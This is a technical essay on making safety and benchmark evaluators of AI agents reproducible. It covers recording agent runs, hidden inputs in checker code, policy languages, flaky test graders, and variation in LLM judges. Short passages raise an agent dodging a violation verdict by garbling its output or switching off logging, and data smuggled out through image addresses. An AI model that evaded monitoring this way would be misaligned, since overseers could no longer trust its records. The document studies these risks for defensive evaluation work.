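According to its abstract, *WebArena Verified* reduced wrong fails by "approximately 11%" on the one baseline agent tested. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If the old scoring wrongly failed 20 of every 100 successful runs, a relative cut would leave about 18 wrong fails, and a cut in percentage points would leave 9. Either way, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of recording, because the audit also corrected reference answers and clarified ambiguous instructions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found five wrong fails among the 23 WebArena failures it audited, so the original benchmark did produce some.

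### How the tasks had to change

Exact matching works only if a correct answer has a predictable form, so ServiceNow had to rewrite tasks as well as evaluators. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes two kinds of change, the milder of which is to specify the answer's format in the request. Task 107, another question about monthly orders, now tells the agent to return a list of objects, each with a "month" field and a "count" field. The agent still has to find the same numbers, but the test now also measures whether it follows a formatting instruction. ServiceNow argues that this adds little difficulty because modern models rarely struggle to produce valid JSON.

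The other change replaces the question. In one group of tasks, "What are the main criticisms of this product? Please extract the relevant sentences." became "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product." An agent used to have to read the reviews, recognise criticism and decide which complaints were the main ones, but now it only has to filter by number of stars and copy the titles. The correct answer now leaves out a four-star review that complains about the battery and includes a two-star review about a late parcel.

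ServiceNow accurately describes the change as a shift from subjective summarisation to objective retrieval, but the score no longer measures whether an agent understands a review. Making a safety rule exact could narrow it in the same way. A company that wants to know whether its agent misled a customer about a refund could check whether the amount the agent stated matches the database. That check would pass an agent that states the right amount but leaves out that the customer must first pay for the return.

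Impossible tasks involve a similar trade-off. In the original test, an agent could get credit for answering "N/A" after barely looking. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* now requires the agent to choose a specific code, such as "not found" or "permission denied", and accepts only the expected one. A random guess among five codes should succeed about one time in five. However, an agent that correctly recognises a task as impossible may now fail for choosing a similar code. The page's examples include two cases an agent could reasonably confuse: a user who lacks the admin role needed to delete a project gets "permission denied", while a billing page disabled for the user's role gets "action not allowed".

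The fixed form catches some wrong passes by requiring agents to declare whether they retrieved information, changed something or only navigated. An agent that was asked for data but only opened the page containing it passed under the original scoring and fails under the new scoring.

### Blind spots in the recording

An evaluator that works from a recording can judge only what the recorder captured. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* acknowledges that its network checks cannot verify how a page looked, whether it showed a given text, what its scripts held in memory, or what loaded after the page first appeared. But these checks keep working when the website is redesigned, while a check that searches for a particular button would break.

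Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, found a more serious gap. Their agent writes a program that mostly calls a website's programming interface instead of clicking through pages. When it creates a forum post this way, the evaluator marks the task as failed even though the post exists, because it checks for a particular form submission from the browser. Chow and colleagues therefore went back to checking the agent's answer or the resulting state of the website. They also left out tasks such as drafting a message without submitting it, which they considered impossible to evaluate. Even with the audited wording, they judged 42 of 623 single-site tasks ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably.

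The missing forum post led to a wrong fail, but the same gap in a safety evaluator would lead to a missed violation. If the retailer records only its agent's browser, an agent that sends the customer file through a programming interface leaves no trace in the record. It is safer to record at a point that every route has to pass through, such as the company's outgoing network connection, and to store the final state. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0 rc.1*, the notes to an early release, network traces "now cover backend checks". But a request and a successful response show only that the website accepted a change. A copy of the relevant database rows at the end of the run would show what the website stored.

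Missing data may lead a model judge to fail runs that succeeded. *RMSWeb* (2026) re-examined runs that a judge working mainly from screenshots had marked as failures. In about 42 per cent of the wrong fails it identified, the screenshots could not confirm success, but the page data that the agent had read contained the key facts. The developers were reviewing their own agent's failures and had an interest in finding the judge's mistakes. Still, their result suggests that the record should at least contain everything the agent had in front of it. GroundEval also depends on its recorder capturing all of this data.

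### Storage, privacy and unanswered questions

Complete records take up space. ServiceNow's *Utilities* describes a network log of 786 KB with 359 entries. Removing images, fonts, style sheets and scripts reduced it to 184 KB and 50 entries, and ServiceNow says such trimming leaves the scores unchanged. For a company with 100,000 runs a day, it would cut storage from about 79 to 18 gigabytes daily. But the trimming is safe only while the evaluator keeps checking for the same things. Attackers can smuggle out stolen data in the web address of an image, and an evaluator looking for such leaks would miss them in a log without image requests.

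The records can also be a security risk. HAR files hold headers and page contents, and the headers of a logged-in session often include the cookies that keep the user logged in, so a thief who obtains the log may be able to take over the account. This risk hardly matters on WebArena's private test sites, but it is serious for the retailer, so its record holds a hash and a label in place of the file. Hashing the recipient's email address would do little to hide it, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

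Deletion is awkward too, since removing a customer's name from a record changes the record's hash. The retailer can avoid this by keeping personal data in separate files that the record refers to by hash. It can then delete a file without changing the record, but later evaluators and reviewers won't be able to examine that file.

A pure evaluator also cannot get clarification while it is judging. If a manager's approval reads "send them the usual", a human reviewer can phone the manager and ask whether the usual includes this file. With a pure evaluator, the retailer can ask before judging starts and add the dated answer to the record. But somebody has to anticipate the question, and the manager's recollection in June is weaker evidence than a clear approval in March would have been.

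### When a field is missing: "cannot judge"

Records can be incomplete because recorders fail, people delete files, and old records lack fields that new rules need. If the programmer has not specified how to handle missing data, the verdict depends on the code's default behaviour. An evaluator that treats a missing list of approvals as an empty one will report a violation, while one that treats a missing revocation time as "never revoked" will pass the email. Both verdicts are repeatable even though no evidence supports them.

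The record format should therefore distinguish "none" from "unknown". An empty list of approvals means that the recorder checked and found none. If the field is absent, it is unknown whether there were any approvals, and the evaluator can return a third verdict, "cannot judge". That verdict would have suited the public agent runs without approvals that Kekatos and colleagues checked.

A missing field doesn't always prevent a verdict. The customer-data rule has the form

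violation = file sent AND outside address AND customer data AND no valid approval

and a single false condition is enough for "no violation". If the label is missing but the address was internal, or a valid approval existed, the label makes no difference. The evaluator should return "cannot judge" only if one possible value of the missing field would produce a violation and another would not. Logicians know this scheme as Kleene's strong three-valued logic. It also saves the retailer work, because the privacy officer has to label only the files that went outside without a valid approval.

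Teams then have to decide how to count these verdicts. ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results* gives runs with missing or malformed files the status "error" and a score of zero. Its sample summary lists 87 successes, 12 failures and one error, but its pass-rate script divides successes by all runs, so the error counts as a failure. That is tolerable in a test of ability, but in a safety report it would count a recording failure as a violation. Counting errors as passes instead would make the agent look safer whenever recording failed. It is better to report a range. If 1,000 runs include 12 violations and 30 that the evaluator cannot judge, the violation rate for those runs lies between 1.2 and 4.2 per cent.

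The evaluator should also return the name of the missing field, so that the team can tell what caused the error. A lost network log is the tester's fault, but in another example on the same page, the status is "error" because the software could not parse the agent's answer, which may be the agent's fault. If an agent can escape a "violation" verdict by producing garbled output or switching off the log, the team needs a separate rule that counts either action as a violation.

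## Writing the evaluator so that the same record always gets the same verdict

A complete record removes the need for live lookups, but an evaluator can still give different verdicts on it from one run to the next. This is because programs in ordinary languages take some values from the machine that runs them, often with nothing in the code to show it.

### Hidden inputs in ordinary code

The clock is the easiest of these to find, because searching the code for `now()` turns up most uses. The machine's time zone is easier to miss. If an expiry is recorded without a time zone, Python converts it using the machine's setting, so in the British summer a server on London time and a server on UTC can give different verdicts on the same email.

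Evaluators sometimes sample a record at random to save time. Suppose an evaluator checks 50 randomly chosen messages from a very long run for customers' home addresses. If one message in a hundred contains an address, the sample includes at least one about 40 per cent of the time, so the same record fails in some evaluations and passes in most. A fixed seed, the starting value from which a program computes its random numbers, makes the sample repeatable. But a later version of the random-number library may produce different numbers from the same seed, so checking every message is safer.

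Python sets have no fixed iteration order, and by default the order of text values in a set can change each time Python starts. Suppose the evaluator puts the identifiers of matching approvals in a set and tests only the first. If one approval has expired and another is still valid, the verdict depends on which comes first. The programmer should test all the approvals, or sort the identifiers before choosing one.

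Locale settings determine which language's conventions a program follows. On a machine set to Turkish, Java's standard lower-case function turns "RETAILER.EXAMPLE" into "retaıler.example", with a dotless i. The result no longer matches "retailer.example" on the list of internal domains, so an internal email looks external. Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, allows é to be stored as one character or as an e followed by an accent, and a plain comparison treats the two as different. That result is wrong, but it is the same on every machine. Converting all text to one standard form before comparing it fixes the error.

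Sums can depend on the order of addition, because computers round most decimal fractions. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If the limit on refunds is £0.60, only the first total exceeds it. The order can change from run to run when a program divides a long sum among several processor cores. Storing money as whole pence avoids the problem.

A time-out makes the verdict depend on how fast the machine is running. An evaluator that stops a slow text search after one second and treats that as "nothing found" will pass more records on a busy machine. A limit on the number of steps stops the search at the same point on every machine.

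Finally, the libraries are part of f, so a change of library version can change a verdict. New time zone data can move an expiry by an hour if a country has changed its clocks, and a new address parser may extract a different domain from an oddly written recipient address. The retailer should fix the exact version of every library and store the list with each verdict.

### The customer-data check, before and after

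The naive check looks harmless in pseudocode. The comments mark its hidden inputs.

```
check(record):
    for email in record.emails_with_files:
        approval = approval_system.find(email.file)[0]    # network, order
        expired  = approval.expires_at < now()            # clock
        outside  = email.domain not in directory.fetch()  # network
        customer = ask_model("Customer data?", email.file)  # model
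        if outside and customer and expired:
            return "violation"
    return "no violation"
```

It also crashes when there is no approval at all, and a missing approval is the clearest violation of the rule. The pure version uses only the data in its two arguments.

```
check(record, rules):
    verdicts = [judge(e, record, rules) for e in record.events
                if e.tool in rules.sending_tools
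                and e.file_hash is not null]
    if "violation" in verdicts:     return "violation"
    if "cannot judge" in verdicts:  return "cannot judge"
    return "no violation"
```

judge(event, record, rules):
    sent_at = event[rules.time_of_sending]
    conditions = [
        is_outside(event.recipient, record.internal_domains),
        is_customer_data(event.file_hash, record.labels),
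        NOT has_valid_approval(event, sent_at, record.approvals)
    ]
    if false in conditions:    return "no violation"
    if unknown in conditions:  return "cannot judge"
    return "violation"

has_valid_approval(event, sent_at, approvals):
    if approvals is missing:  return unknown
    return any(a.file_hash == event.file_hash
               and a.recipient == event.recipient
               and sent_at < a.expires_at
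               and (a.revoked_at is null or sent_at < a.revoked_at)
               for a in approvals.values)
```

Each condition is true, false or unknown, and negating unknown gives unknown. The setting `time_of_sending` specifies which recorded time the company chose to use. `any` looks at every approval, so their order makes no difference. The written rule left unclear whether an email sent at exactly 17:00:00, when the approval expires, is late. The `<` in `sent_at < a.expires_at` means that it is.

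The pseudocode leaves out a format check, which should come first and return "cannot judge" if an event or approval lacks a time. It also leaves out the "inapplicable" verdict, which a full version would return for a run in which the agent sent no customer data outside.

### Languages that shut hidden inputs out

A programmer can keep hidden inputs out of an evaluator by coding carefully and reviewing the code, or by using a language that can't access them. Several such languages exist for writing access rules and build systems, and a team could also use them to judge stored records.

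Amazon Web Services uses Cedar to decide who may do what in an application. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe its decision procedure as deterministic, meaning that it always finishes and gives the same answer for the same request, data and policies. Policies have no side effects or general loops. A policy that depends on the time reads it from the request's context, which the calling program fills in. For a stored record, that program would supply the time of sending.

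Cedar also removes some of the smaller hidden inputs. According to its documentation, two sets with the same members are equal whatever their order, and decimal numbers have at most four digits after the point. But its text patterns have only a wildcard that stands for any characters, so a rule can't match sixteen digits in a row, as in a payment card number. In the grammar that Cutler and colleagues give, a policy can test whether a set contains certain values but can't add up a list or apply a condition to each member. The retailer's program would therefore have to find the matching approval before calling Cedar. If it took the first one from an unordered set, order would again be a hidden input, this time in code outside Cedar. Cedar also denies any request that no policy permits, so the program would need a separate test for "cannot judge".

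These limits let Cutler and colleagues convert policies into logical formulas, which a solver can use to find any request that two versions of a policy treat differently. In their example, a rewritten rule was meant to stop interns from creating task lists. The solver found that the new rule also stopped an intern from viewing the lists he owned.

Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is for short conditions inside a larger program. Google Open Source says it changes no values, runs in linear time and isn't Turing-complete, so it can't express every computation. *What is CEL?*, the documentation for an independent implementation, says the language doesn't allow recursion, open-ended loops, or access to files or the network. An example in *cel 0.14.4*, the documentation for a Rust version, tests whether a request falls within a 24-hour window by subtracting one supplied time from another,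 without reading a clock.

Starlark looks like Python and suits longer rules. Google developed it for Bazel, a tool that builds software from source code. Bazel (2017) explains that the language, then called Skylark, had to give the same results every time, so it forbids access to files, the network, the date and the time, and fixes the order of dictionaries. Once Bazel has loaded a file, it makes that file's values read-only so that parallel tasks cannot interfere with each other. Starlark also forbids recursion, according to Bazel's *Starlark Language*, which rules out the usual way of searching data nested to an unknown depth.

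The program that runs CEL or Starlark can add functions that cause the same record to get different verdicts. *Starlark Built-ins*, the documentation for a small agent toolkit, lists added functions that return the current time, a random number and the machine's environment settings. Writing an evaluator in Starlark therefore doesn't guarantee reproducible verdicts, and a reviewer also needs the list of added functions.

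By contrast, Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, has functions that send web requests, look up internet addresses, read the clock, draw random numbers and generate unique identifiers, as listed in Open Policy Agent's *Rego Built-ins*. The two-line example in Styra's *Rego Built-in Function* tests whether a time in the input is earlier than the current time, which was the retailer's original mistake. The random function gives a consistent result within one evaluation, according to Open Policy Agent's *Assignment and Equality*, but re-scoring needs consistency between evaluations.

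A team can block these functions with a capabilities file, which lists the functions a policy may use. Open Policy Agent's *Operations* describes this file and a command that checks policies against it. The file can also limit which hosts a policy may contact, and Open Policy Agent warns that leaving out this setting allows remote schemas from any host. Removing `time.now_ns` from the list is not enough, because some functions read the clock less obviously. For example, `io.jwt.decode_verify`, which verifies signed login tokens, compares a token's expiry with the current time unless the policy supplies a different time.

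| Task | Cedar | CEL | Starlark | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clock or the network | No | If the host adds a function | If the host adds a function | Yes, unless removed |
| Test every approval in a list | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add up the refunds in a run | No | If the host adds a function | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a file through many copies | If the host supplies the links | If the host adds a function | Yes, with a loop over the events | Yes |

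For the customer-data rule, CEL or Starlark would be enough. Cedar makes the most sense for a company that already uses it to control permissions, because the company could then apply the same policies to old records. Ordinary Python can be just as repeatable, but only if somebody checks the code.

### Graders that run software tests

Many tests of coding agents grade the work by running software tests on the code that the agent wrote. Such a grader contains no model, and people often call it deterministic, but it is not a pure function. It executes the agent's code and every library that the code loads, so any hidden input can come back through code that the evaluator's author has never read. The machine becomes an input too:

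v = f(code, tests, clock, memory, processor load)

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. A typical flaky test starts a server, waits up to two seconds for a response, and fails if the machine is too busy to respond by then.

The machine that runs an evaluation can change published scores by more than the gap between leading models. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six resource settings on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which agents carry out at a computer's command line. The strictest setting killed a task's container (the closed environment in which the agent works) as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, while the loosest had no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 per cent under the strictest setting to 0.5 per cent under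 the loosest, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

Most of that rise came from the test becoming easier rather than from fewer crashes. As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1 per cent, but the success rate changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because agents could now succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries.

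On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in existing software projects, the effect was smaller. Five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, but has not measured this formally. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched.

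These figures cover whole runs, in which the agent worked under the same limits as the tests, so they don't show how often a test suite alone would change its verdict on finished code. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) has the same limitation. It collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of that benchmark, and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. To isolate the grader, a team has to keep the agent's final files and run the tests on them many times.

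Infrastructure problems can also prevent tasks from being run at all. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini for this reason. The missing 23 are 4.6 per cent of the benchmark, more than the gap that Anthropic tells readers to distrust.

A team can still have a pure evaluator if it runs the tests separately. It runs them beforehand, preferably more than once, and stores every result in the record with the container's identifier, the resource limits and the reason for any crash. The evaluator then applies a fixed rule to those results, for example that every test must pass in every run. If the system killed a test for using too much memory, the evaluator can return "cannot judge" instead of failing the agent. Re-scoring the same record will always give the same verdict, although a new set of test runs might lead to a different one.

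Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, make a similar distinction for software development in general. They let a language model's work vary but fix the conditions for accepting its result before the work starts. However, those conditions may include tests and human approval, and a flaky test can pass once and fail the next time under the same condition. The team therefore also needs to store the evidence.

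### Testing for determinism

The obvious test is to run the evaluator many times on one record and see whether the verdict changes. If each re-run independently has a probability p of changing the verdict, the chance that n re-runs all leave it unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. So if 300 re-runs produce no change, p is below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With 3,000 re-runs, the limit is about 0.1 per cent.

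The bound holds only for conditions that varied during the test. Suppose a programmer runs the naive customer-data check 300 times between 16:55 and 16:56, and the approval expires at 17:00. All 300 verdicts agree, but the same check would give a different verdict ten minutes later. The order of the set of approvals also stays the same while the program keeps running, so a loop of 300 calls inside one program would miss a fault that depends on that order. Restarting the program a few times would probably expose it.

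It is therefore better to change the conditions on purpose.

| Change between runs | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Move the clock forward a year and change the time zone | Comparison with the present; times without a zone |
| Disconnect the network and block file access | A leftover lookup |
| Restart the program and change its random seeds | Random sampling; order of sets |
| Set the system language to Turkish | Text functions that follow the locale |
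| Use another type of processor and number of cores | Order of addition |
| Keep the machine busy with other work | Time-outs |
| Judge the records in a different order | Values left over from an earlier record |

The last change matters because a programmer may save time by storing data between calls, such as a list of recipients already looked up. The verdict on one record then depends on which records came before it. Library versions should stay fixed throughout, because changing a version changes the evaluator.

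The test set also needs records that reach every branch of the code. The naive check, for example, reads an approval's expiry only when the agent has emailed a file, so a record without such an email would never show the fault. The comparison should cover the evaluator's whole output, including its reasons, because two runs can reach the same verdict for different reasons. The programmer can check the test itself by deliberately adding a call to the clock to the evaluator and seeing whether the test catches it.

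### AgentRewind: 82 evaluators and the cost of writing them

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of evaluators in unusual detail. The researchers built MettleBench, a collection of 82 engineering tasks, to test a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point after a mistake. Each task has 5 to 12 criteria, 640 in all. Each task's evaluator is a Python program that checks the agent's final files against the criteria in a fixed order, without using a model.

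To show that the verdicts are deterministic, Zhuang and colleagues read the source code of all 82 evaluators. None draws a random number, uses the network or generates a unique identifier, but two read the clock. One of these only shifts the modification times of files by a fixed amount, so its verdict does not depend on when it runs. The other starts a local service and waits a limited time for it to respond. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that timing can affect this evaluator's result, yet they also say that identical final states always receive identical verdicts.

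That claim needs an exception for the second evaluator, and perhaps for others. The audit covered the evaluators' own code, but one criterion in the paper's worked example requires a repaired scanning tool to pass its unit tests. To check this, the evaluator must run the tool as the agent left it, and an agent could easily write a tool whose output depends on the order of a set.

Zhuang and colleagues ran 656 combinations of task, model and strategy three times each, and in 25.3 per cent of them the three runs did not all end with the same verdict. They rightly decline to call this evaluator noise, since the agent took a different path each time. For the same reason, the figures do not show whether the evaluator always gives the same record the same verdict. The share of tasks with matching verdicts ranged from 48.8 to 90.2 per cent across strategies, although the evaluator code was the same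 throughout.

The reference solutions are better evidence. Each task comes with a script that solves it, and all 82 scripts passed both during construction and in a later run. By the 3/n rule, the average chance of a changed verdict is below about 4 per cent. This estimate applies only to correct solutions and to whatever conditions differed between the two runs.

The evaluators average 379 non-empty lines, almost five times the 79-line average of the reference solutions. In total, the evaluators have 31,056 lines, or about 49 per criterion. A model judge might need only a paragraph of instructions for each task.

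Zhuang and colleagues had a language model write the evaluators, along with the tasks and the reference solutions. Each task then had to pass three automatic checks. The reference solution had to meet every criterion, a run that did the steps in the wrong order had to fail at the expected point, and the untouched files had to fail. These checks catch an evaluator that passes everything or nothing. They are less likely to catch one that fails correct work, because they test only one correct solution per task, and the same model wrote both that solution and the evaluator.

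People reviewed the tasks as a whole but did not check every criterion by hand. At 200 lines an hour, reading all the evaluators closely would take about 155 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The effort is easier to justify for the retailer, because a single evaluator for the customer-data rule can judge every run the company records, while a benchmark needs a new evaluator for each task.

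## When the judgment needs a model: how much verdicts vary and what fixing them costs

The retailer's evaluator reads the customer-data label from the record, but somebody has to supply that label. A privacy officer can label a few files a day. If the agent sends hundreds, the retailer will probably use a language model, whose labels may vary.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a score for every possible token at each step. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. The same question may still get different answers, because the scores can shift slightly between runs.

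Each score comes from very long sums, and rounding makes their results depend on the order of addition, as with the refund total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and −1000:

```
(1000 + 4) − 1000  →  1000 − 1000  →  0
(1000 − 1000) + 4  →  0 + 4        →  4
```

In the first line, 1004 rounds to 1000 and the 4 disappears. If this sum is the score for "yes" and the score for "no" is 3, the order of addition decides the answer. Real machines keep more digits, so the differences are usually tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost the same score.

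*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the order of addition changes because of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. The size of the batch depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can do whole sums by itself, but when it is small, the software splits each sum among several cores to keep them all busy and then adds up the parts, which changes the order. The article argues that a more common explanation, that the GPU's many parallel cores finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong, because repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same numbers each time.

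The retailer's labelling step therefore has the form

label = f(file, question, model, batch, hardware, software)

and with a hosted model the retailer controls only the first two inputs and part of the third.

Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight.

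These changes seem to occur only when the top two token scores are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a very small model, first with each text processed alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices (0.19 per cent), all among the 4.3 per cent of choices where the top two scores were closest. Processing each text alone a second time changed no choices.

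If the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, a rate of 0.19 per cent per token gives about a 43 per cent chance of at least one change, assuming changes are independent. Most such changes would only swap one phrase for another, but the rest of the output builds on the new wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. It also reports that the number and version of the GPUs can change the answers. A hosted service may alter both without telling its customers.

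### Four judges, ten runs each

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026), who works at Google, measured how often such variation changes a verdict. He ran four model judges on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero, and the version the service reported for each judge stayed the same throughout. Ten models had each answered the questions in three public benchmarks once, and each judge assessed these stored answers ten times. Any change in a verdict therefore came from the judge or the service running it.

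In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares an answer with a fixed reference answer and picks the better one or declares a tie. In MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and a flip occurs when the higher-scoring of two models changes between runs. Ayyagari calculates each flip rate over all pairs of the ten runs.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (first turn) |
|---|---|---|---|
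| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% |

Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on about 87 per cent of the comparisons in the first two benchmarks. On the rest, two runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time. By comparison, one dissenting verdict in ten makes 20 per cent of pairs of runs disagree, and an even split makes 56 per cent disagree. Ayyagari treats the comparisons with mixed verdicts as a rough stand-in for close calls, though an ambiguous question could also produce mixed verdicts.

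Gemini's rankings of the ten models hardly changed between runs, because each model had 500 or more verdicts and the flips largely cancelled out. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in every run, and no model went from beating the reference to losing to it. Only models with almost equal scores swapped places, such as two versions of Meta's Llama, which did so in four of the ten runs on AlpacaEval 2. Sonnet 4.5's rankings varied more, and on Arena-Hard its top three differed in at least 51 per cent of pairs of runs.

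The number of questions was the main limit on the rankings' precision, and a judge with a flip rate of zero would not have improved it much. On Arena-Hard, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's ranking were too close to separate statistically, and Ayyagari calculates that six would still be too close if the judge never varied.

For safety work, the flip rate on single verdicts matters more than the stability of the ranking. If the retailer labelled 10,000 files twice with a judge as variable as Gemini was on Arena-Hard, about 490 labels would differ. The number of files labelled as customer data might barely change, but any of those differences could turn a run's verdict from "no violation" into "violation", and the company that supplied the agent will dispute individual runs.

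The true flip rates may be higher than Ayyagari's figures, because the study did not stop the service from saving an answer and returning it again. If the service did this more for some models than others, that could also explain part of the gap between Haiku and the Sonnet models. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the service permits, and a larger one might make it more or less stable. The study also did not isolate the causes of the flips. Possible causes include batching and the design of models that route each token to a few specialised parts of the network, where the routing may depend on other customers' requests.

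In a pilot, about 24 per cent of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict, apparently because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Requiring a fixed reply format almost eliminated the problem. A safety evaluator should still have a rule for unreadable replies, and "cannot judge" is a better default than "no violation".

### Repeat runs of safety judges

Ayyagari tested judgments of general quality, and safety judges might do better or worse. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models that handle images and text stay safe over several turns of conversation, ran its judge three times on identical outputs. The average safety scores varied very little between runs, much less than they differed between models. That supports the benchmark's comparisons between models, but it reveals little about single verdicts, because Gemini's averages were also steady while one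 verdict in twenty flipped.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined individual questions and found that the benefit of temperature zero depends on the model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 questions, with a flip rate of 50 per cent on one of them.

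Judges on one platform showed a forty-fold range, so the retailer can't use a figure from another study. It could label 200 of its own files ten times each, including plenty of borderline ones, with caching turned off, which would take 2,000 model calls. Fewer runs would give a weak estimate for each file, because even after five identical labels, the chance that the next one differs could be as high as about 45 per cent.

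### Running the model on fixed terms

If the retailer downloads a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and runs the model on its own machines, it can control the batch. The simplest method is to process one file at a time, as in the experiment where repeat runs changed nothing. This leaves most of a GPU's capacity unused, because a GPU is efficient only when it handles many requests together.

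Thinking Machines Lab's alternative is batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The company had to rewrite three operations that involve long sums. The hardest was attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Ordinary software might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 at one moment and a different number of parts at another. The new version always uses parts of a fixed size, for example three of 256 and a remainder of 232, so the order stays the same. With this software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

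Batch-invariant processing is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, one GPU produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds using the serving program vLLM on its default settings. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. At 42 seconds, the retailer would need about 1.6 times as many GPUs to handle the same volume. The company had put little work into optimisation, so later versions may be faster.

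The serving programs SGLang and vLLM have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on the company's work. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested vLLM's batch-invariant setting on 55 cases whose scores had already flipped in an earlier run. With ordinary vLLM, 22 of them changed label again, but with the batch-invariant setting none did, and the text of the answers also stayed the same. Because the test used only cases already known to be unstable, 22 in 55 is not an estimate of the usual flip rate, but the drop to zero is good evidence that batching caused the flips on that system.

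Thinking Machines Lab warns that even with batch invariance, a different GPU or software version may produce different numbers. The retailer would have to keep using the same GPU type and software version, and keep spare GPUs, for as long as it wanted identical verdicts. It would also be limited to models whose weights it can download, which excludes all four of Ayyagari's judges.

### Storing each verdict and reading it back

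The retailer can instead keep using a hosted model but ask it about each file only once. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) applies this method to the long-term memory of AI agents. In Wang's example, an agent's memory records that Alice takes penicillin, and a later entry lists amoxicillin. If a model decides which entry to keep, it may choose differently when somebody replays the history. TOKI therefore logs each decision under a key made up of all the inputs to the call, including the facts, the prompt, the random seed, the model and the temperature. Every later call with the same key reads the decision from the log.

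Wang proves that, within the paper's formal model of database transactions, such a log is necessary for consistent replays. None of the deployed systems that Wang audited had one. For the retailer, the method would look like this:

```
label(file, question, model, settings):
    key = hash(file, question, model, settings)
    if key is not in store:
        store.add_if_absent(key, ask_model(file, question))
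    return store[key]
```

The `add_if_absent` step matters when two programs request a judgment on the same file at once and get different answers. The store keeps the first answer it receives, and both programs then read that one. Since this function may call a model, it has to run before the evaluator does.

Storage and hashing cost almost nothing, and re-scoring old records becomes fully repeatable. But a new file has no stored label, and neither does an old file with one extra comma, because its hash is different. If the retailer rewords its question to the model, every key changes and the retailer has to label every file again. The stored label is also just the model's first answer. If the model would label a file as customer data in six runs out of ten, there is a 40% chance that the log keeps a different label.

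An outsider can confirm which label the retailer stored but can't reproduce it. A retailer that disliked a label could change one word of the question and try again until it got a label it preferred. The log should therefore keep every call, including those whose labels the retailer didn't use.

### Asking several times and voting

*The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Suppose a judge is wrong on any record with probability 0.1 in each run, and the runs are independent. A majority of five is wrong if three, four or five runs are wrong:

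10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

If each verdict has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority vote of five cuts the error rate to 0.86 per cent for five times the cost. Real judges rarely err this way. The flips Ayyagari found were concentrated in about one comparison in eight, and some errors recur on every run, so the benefit of voting depends on how the errors are spread over the records.

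| How a 10% error rate arises | One run | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every record has a 10% chance of error in each run | 10% | 0.86% |
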